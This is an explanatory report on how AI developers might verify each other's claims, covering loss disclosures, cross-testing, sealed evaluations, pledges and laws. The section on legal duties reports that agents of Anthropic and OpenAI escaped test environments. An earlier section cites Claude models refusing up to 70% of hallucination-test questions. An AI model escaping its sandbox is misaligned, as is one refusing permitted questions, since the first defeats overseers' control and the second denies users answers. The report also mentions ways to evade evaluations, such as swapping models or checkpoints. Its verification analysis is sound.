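Parts of this system, such as Nvidia's signed catalogue and Sigstore's public log, are in use for downloadable models. In its guide, the Coalition for Secure AI says that signing protects B from impostors if B has already signed all its models, but this helps only users who know that B signs them all. Under the guide, each organisation decides which signers to trust and what to require of them. The coalition also suggests that model-sharing sites reject uploads with invalid signatures, which would give those sites some of the power that browsers have.

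For closed models, UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* reports that developers would have to publish a fingerprint of every model they release, and that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy the system. None of these accounts mentions a list of weight commitments shared by several developers. Such a list may exist unnoticed, but FlashProve's fingerprints cannot yet support a working one, because no developer uses them to prove its replies to customers.

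## What else gets developers to verify each other?

A preload list helps once a few developers supply proofs, but someone has to get those few to start. Developers, evaluators and governments have tried or proposed several ways to get them to start. The table shows which of the developers' reasons for waiting each one addresses.

| Mechanism | Reason for waiting that it addresses | Status in December 2026 |
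|---|---|---|
| One developer discloses first | Each wants the other to go first | OpenAI and Anthropic have both published loss curves |
| Developers test each other's models | The risk of opening up alone | OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025 |
| Neutral evaluators and sealed tests | Exposure of secrets | Pilots |
| Conditional pledges | The risk of opening up alone | Proposal |
| Coalitions and subsidies | Early adopters pay before they benefit | Small beginnings |
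| Bundling with products | Early adopters pay before they benefit | In use for customer privacy |
| Legal duties | Gains from cheating or refusing | In force in the EU, pending in the US Congress |

### Disclosing first

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pre-training loss of its models since GPT-3.5, a figure AI companies usually keep secret. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The tester takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, then averages the results over all tokens. This average is also called log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

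OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing major results in mathematics. Pachocki expects models to gain further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68. He proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and stay within each limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

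Such a limit could apply soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A developer with a loss of 0.76 would reach 0.70 in less than five months at the newer rate, compared with almost three years at the older one.

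Pachocki accepted that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but considered shared safety measures more urgent. Microsoft soon reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish theirs too, though he thought securities law might prevent Anthropic, which had just gone public, from doing so before 14 December. Anthropic published its curve on 4 December, which *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) described as "responding in kind". Anthropic also released a training-compute figure that day, and IT之家 reports that Sam McCandlish acknowledged this put it at a competitive disadvantage.

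This exchange is some evidence that one developer's disclosure can lead to another's. But Anthropic was also under public pressure and may have published for that reason. It also went second, so it could study OpenAI's figures before deciding. A loss figure shows how good a base model is without showing how to build one, so neither company gave away much. Developers might be slower to reciprocate if the first disclosure were a full training record.

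A few days earlier, on 30 November, Dario Amodei had announced that Anthropic would postpone pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research runs continue and Anthropic's chips are still in use for other work, so a rival would need something like audited compute records to confirm the delay.

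### Matched but not verified

The two companies' loss figures are hard to compare, partly because developers split text into tokens differently. Suppose A and B have equally good models and test them on the same 12,000-byte file. Both models have the same total loss, but B's tokenizer splits the file into more pieces:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the file | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Total loss | 2,700 | 2,700 |
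| Loss per token | 0.90 | 0.675 |
| Loss in bits per byte | 0.32 | 0.32 |

B would already be past a limit of 0.68 if measured per token, while A would seem years behind. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggested reporting bits per byte for this reason. Mowshowitz notes a concern that a tokenizer change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may have affected even OpenAI's own curve.

Even in bits per byte, losses measured on different test data are not directly comparable. OpenAI measured loss on its own codebase, and a model trained on a lot of similar code will do better there than an equally capable model trained mostly on novels. Pachocki acknowledges that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained them on. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves can be compared, because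 Anthropic used its own data and units. Microsoft's 0.819 is directly comparable with OpenAI's figures because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer and had permission to use OpenAI's test set. Suleyman called that access a special case.

Anthropic therefore matched OpenAI's disclosure, but neither company gave the other a way to verify its measurements. Outsiders can't repeat them because the base models and the test text are private. A neutral evaluator could choose new text, run both base models on it inside a trusted execution environment and publish only the bits per byte.

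If the loss determined whether a developer could continue, the developer would benefit from a worse score. Developer A could submit a checkpoint from halfway through training and claim it was the finished base model. Comparing weights would not expose this, because A's final model does descend from that checkpoint. The evaluator would also need a training record showing where the run ended.

Kaplan's main objection is that pre-training loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which can make a model far more capable without changing that loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures he used for OpenAI's models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

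| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warns that developers could game the measure, and that limiting pre-training alone might push them to rely more on reinforcement learning. Pachocki had already listed the omission of reasoning as a weakness and proposed combining loss with other measurements. The two companies therefore disagree less about the facts than about how much this omission matters. Until they settle that, A and B could verify each other's loss figures perfectly and still disagree about how to respond to them.

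### Testing each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings, and both published them on 27 August.

Each company found problems in the other's models. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, concluded that o3 and o4-mini behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in its tests for made-up facts.

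Each company knew which model it was testing only from the name in the other's public API, which does not prove which weights produced a reply. Both companies also relaxed some of the safety filters around their models for the tests, which made the models themselves easier to study but meant that testers saw a configuration ordinary customers did not get. The relaxed filters may also have let each company recognise the other's test traffic. A dishonest company could have sent that traffic to a better-behaved model, though nothing suggests that either did.

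Opening up in this way carried little risk because both companies already sold access to these models. It also revealed less than an inspection would have. Bowman and colleagues could not use tests that require a model's private reasoning, and they left out o3-pro because it did not work with their tools. Some of OpenAI's tests replayed conversations that its testers had designed to exploit weaknesses in OpenAI's own models. Claude's good results on them were therefore unsurprising, and a rival's tests may miss the most important faults in a model it doesn't know well.

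Access can also end at any time. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools in the month the results came out, over an alleged breach of its terms of service. The tests had already finished, but if A and B relied on regular tests of this kind, a commercial dispute could stop the testing when trust was lowest. A written agreement could keep the evaluation accounts open during disputes.

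### Evaluators inside the company

A neutral evaluator can see developer A's secrets and tell developer B only the conclusion, so A risks less by opening up. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organisations, and Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has announced it will also allow some form of embedded evaluators. According to UA.News, Amodei wants federal law to require embedded evaluators and give them the same access as employees.

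An evaluator who works inside the company for months can notice things that a visitor would miss, such as a large training job that nobody mentioned in an interview. But B has to trust someone who depends on A for access. One limit of METR's review of Anthropic was that Anthropic could redact the evidence behind METR's conclusions. An evaluator may also become friendly with the staff, or avoid criticism that could end the arrangement.

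Who chooses the evaluator therefore matters a lot, because B will suspect that an evaluator chosen by A is lenient, and A will worry that one chosen by B is a spy. A and B could each propose three candidates and strike out any they object to, or they could have two evaluators from different organisations work together and publish any disagreements.

### Inspecting the code before it runs

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. A developer that sees the questions may train on them, deliberately or by accident, which would make them useless as a test. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect evaluators' secrets particularly poorly.

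OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried a solution in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe how the two organisations approved a program before it ran on their data:

1. Anthropic supplied a model and the institute supplied test questions. Each also published a fake version in the same format.
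2. A researcher wrote the evaluation program using the fakes, and submitted it with rules for how it could use the real data.
3. Both organisations read the program and the rules. They could also check an attestation from the machine that would run it.
4. Once both had approved, the model and the questions went through encrypted connections into a trusted execution environment on a cloud server.
5. The server ran the approved program, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

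The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call, including only 71 seconds for the transfer and computation. The pilot used stand-in assets to test the procedure for reaching agreement, so neither side risked a real secret. The model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the questions were five rows from a public biology dataset.

Google DeepMind took that risk in 2026. On 27 August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced that outside evaluators had tested a Gemini Flash Lite model without seeing its weights or letting Google see their questions. The evaluators were Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, which used prompts that no model had ever processed. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says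 that OpenMined's 2024 pilot, unlike this one, did not protect truly confidential assets on both sides.

Mutual inspection is harder when the code is secret. A might not want to show B how its model is built, while B would worry that hidden code could copy B's questions to A. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting each side black out parts of its code, as long as software confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. For example, the list could include a function that adds two grids of numbers but exclude any that send data over a network. B would then know that the hidden code could not leak the questions, even without knowing what the code computes.

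The Gemini test did not fully achieve this. Some of Google's code remained uninspected because rewriting the model to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google also owned the cloud and ran the service that verified the attestation. A rival evaluator would probably want another company to provide both the cloud and the verification service.

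The test also ran on a single 80 GB GPU, while the largest models need many. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) says such methods must become much more efficient to be practical for frontier models. Trask and colleagues consider the computing overhead small, at under 5%, and see legal agreements and code review as the main obstacle. Their figure comes from Nvidia's earlier measurements of one type of GPU, so it is weak evidence about the overhead for a model spread over several machines.

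### What a smaller loss changes

Sealed tests reduce the harm A suffers if it opens up and B does not. In the payoff table used earlier, A got 3 if both opened, 2 if only B opened, 1 if neither did and −2 if only A opened. Suppose a sealed test raises the −2 to 0 because B would learn only a test score. If A thinks B will open with probability p, opening is now worth 3p to A and staying closed is still worth p + 1. The confidence A needs that B will open therefore falls from 75% to 50%. At 70%, opening is worth 2.1 and staying closed is worth 1.7, so A now opens without trusting B any more than before.

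A rival in the prisoner's dilemma version of the game will stay closed no matter how well the test protects its secrets.

### Conditional pledges

A can remove most of the remaining risk by promising to open only if B does. The promise works only if neither side can look at the other's evidence and then back out. A and B could give their evidence to a neutral party, which releases it only after receiving and checking both sets.

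Suppose preparing the evidence costs 0.1. If both submit, each gets 2.9. If only A submits, the neutral party returns A's evidence unopened, and A gets 0.9. A developer that doesn't submit gets 1, whatever the other does. Submitting is therefore better for A when:

2.9p + 0.9(1 − p) > 1, or p > 0.05

A now needs to be only 5% sure of B. The pledge also removes the temptation to withhold evidence while the other side discloses its own, because B sees nothing until it has submitted its evidence. B could still submit false evidence, so the neutral party needs ways to detect it, such as re-running parts of the training.

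Pledges can also get a larger group to adopt verification. In the adoption example, each of five developers would lose 2 by adopting a verification method and gain 1 for every other adopter. Suppose each signs a pledge that takes effect only when at least four have signed. No developer has to adopt before then, and once the pledge takes effect, each signatory has a net gain of at least 3 − 2 = 1.

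Whether a conditional pledge takes effect depends partly on the condition it sets. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, so any one of them can block it, and several have. The Paris climate agreement needed any 55 parties that together produced 55% of emissions to join, and it entered into force within a year. A pledge among AI developers that required every frontier company to sign would give the most reluctant one a veto. If the pledge left out the leading company, the others might not think it worth joining.

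Vague conditions are another weakness. A pledge such as "We will slow down if the others do" leaves each company to decide whether the others have slowed down enough. Pachocki's proposed limit is similarly vague, because it would last until researchers reached a milestone such as a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning. Developers would have to agree in advance on what would count as reaching it.

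### Small coalitions and subsidies

Verification can begin with a few developers that already work together. OpenAI let Microsoft, a longtime partner, use its private test set, which is why their loss figures can be compared. The six companies that signed the White House accord in September agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Sam Altman has suggested that they discuss loss as part of that work.

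In the adoption example, three developers that adopt together break even, and the fourth then gains by joining. But companies with close ties have the least need to check each other. A coalition of three American developers might form quickly and still provide no evidence about a Chinese developer. If the agreement is to slow AI development, a small coalition could even backfire, because its members would hold back while the others caught up.

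A funder could pay the early adopters instead. The first adopter loses 2 on joining, the second loses 1 and the third breaks even. A subsidy of 3, plus a little to persuade the third, would be enough to start adoption, and once all five had joined they would be better off by 10 in total. The funder could also promise to cover losses only if the others failed to join, and would pay nothing if the developers believed the promise and all joined.

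Website certificates are an encouraging precedent. They could once cost almost $1,000, but the nonprofit Let's Encrypt began issuing them free in 2015. Within about five years, almost all page visits used HTTPS. Browsers also began warning users about unencrypted sites in that period, so free certificates don't explain all of the growth.

For AI, philanthropic money has mostly gone into shared tools, which save each developer from building its own system. OpenMined says a multi-year commitment from the funder Coefficient Giving supported its software from early prototypes to the Gemini test. But money cannot easily compensate a developer for exposed secrets. If A fears that an inspection would reveal a training method worth billions of dollars, free software and a grant will not persuade A to allow it.

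### Selling proof as part of a product

Customers may pay for a feature that also makes verification easier. For example, when a hospital buys confidential computing from a developer to protect patient records, the developer provides a server that can attest to the software it runs. The developer then has the hardware and software for attestation even if no rival adopts them, just as an organisation could benefit from SSH on its own machines even if no other organisation used it.

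Credible test results are another possible selling point. A model's good scores are more credible when the questions could not have been in its training data than when the developer simply reports them itself. Trask and colleagues hope customers will eventually see a simple sign of this, like the padlock browsers used to show for HTTPS.

Employees can have a similar effect. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, as saying that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Amodei says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few candidates mention it, and that customers sometimes have the same effect. This is Amodei's account of his own company's influence. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name whatever practice they think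 will help them get hired, which would mislead other companies about its importance.

Products supply the evidence that customers want, but rival developers may need different evidence. Customers who care about privacy want to know that nobody can read their data. Google's Private AI Compute, for example, is designed to meet that need, but it does not show users which weights produced a reply. Few customers will ask how much compute went into training, so bundling evidence with products is more promising for proving which model answered than for proving how it was trained.

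### Legal duties

A law can change the incentives for all developers at once. If developers A and B both have to submit to the same checks, neither has to go first, and a penalty removes the advantage of refusing.

The White House accord of 29 September, in which six companies agreed to internal controls and outside audits, does not go that far. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes a passage that allows for later legislation: "it may make sense to codify these steps". President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) notes that it includes no penalties or means of enforcement. The accord also doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, so a company could comply whether it hired a demanding auditor or a lenient one.

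Three major proposals are before the US Congress, and none is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in what else they require:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, in its revised form, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act** would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
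- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some harm their models cause. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The third comes closest to what A and B need, because evaluators inside both companies could compare training records with what each company reports. Release approval would give a regulator a reason to ask for proof that the deployed model is the one that was tested. Neither would cover a developer outside US jurisdiction.

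Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026). On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after their agents escaped from test environments. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission's powers may not apply to a model that a developer trains and uses only for internal research.

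### When penalties put developers off

Heavier penalties discourage cheating, but they can also discourage honest developers from joining a voluntary scheme, because any test sometimes accuses the innocent. Take the version of the game in which a developer gets 4 by pretending to open. Suppose inspectors catch half of all pretenders, wrongly accuse 5% of honest developers, and impose a penalty F on anyone they accuse. If the other developer opens honestly, the expected payoffs are:

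- opening honestly: 3 − 0.05F
- pretending: 4 − 0.5F

A developer does better by being honest if the penalty, F, is above about 2.2. But if F exceeds 40, an honest developer expects a payoff below the 1 it would get if nobody joined. If inspectors wrongly accused 20% of honest developers, F would have to be between about 3.3 and 10. More accurate tests therefore allow heavier penalties. An independent appeal, with a second test by another method, would also help.

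A compulsory scheme avoids part of this problem because developers cannot stay out, but they may still volunteer less information. Mowshowitz had this kind of concern about Anthropic's loss curve. Under US securities law, investors might ask why the figures were missing from the company's share prospectus, and could challenge every choice behind them. Anthropic published the curve anyway, but a more cautious company might not have. Legislators could reduce this risk by protecting honest errors in safety disclosures and reserving the heaviest penalties for deliberate falsehoods and refusals.

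### A joint nuclear experiment

The United States and the Soviet Union once used joint experiments to get past a dispute over verification. In 1974 they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground nuclear tests of more than 150 kilotons, but the United States did not ratify it for 16 years, largely because of doubts about verification. Seismometers abroad could easily detect a large test, but estimating its size was harder because the same explosion produces a stronger signal in some kinds of rock than in others.

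The Americans wanted to bury a cable near the explosive and measure how fast the shock wave crushed the cable, while the Soviets preferred seismic measurements. In 1988 the two governments tried both methods in the Joint Verification Experiment, with one explosion in Nevada in August and another at the Semipalatinsk site in Kazakhstan in September. Each side sent specialists and equipment to the other's test site.

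The experiment gave both governments measurements of the same explosions and experience hosting each other's inspectors. In 1990 they signed a new verification protocol that allowed both methods, and the treaty entered into force that December. The protocol also let the host use equipment that kept the visitors' cables from picking up secrets about the weapon. Relations between the two countries were improving quickly, so they might have reached agreement without the experiment.

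A and B could do something similar before agreeing on any limit. Each would train a small model with no commercial value in its own data centre, using an amount of compute known only to a neutral party. The other would estimate the amount with its preferred method, such as re-running segments or measuring power. The neutral party would then reveal the true figures. Both companies would learn how accurate the methods are and how much information each method reveals, without risking an important model.

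The comparison is limited because the superpowers had already agreed on a 150-kiloton limit, whereas developers still disagree about whether to limit compute, loss or something else. A nuclear explosion also happens instantly at a known place and shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, while training can last for months in an ordinary-looking data centre, and a developer can split it between sites. If an experiment succeeded at A's declared data centre, B would still learn nothing about a site that A had not declared.
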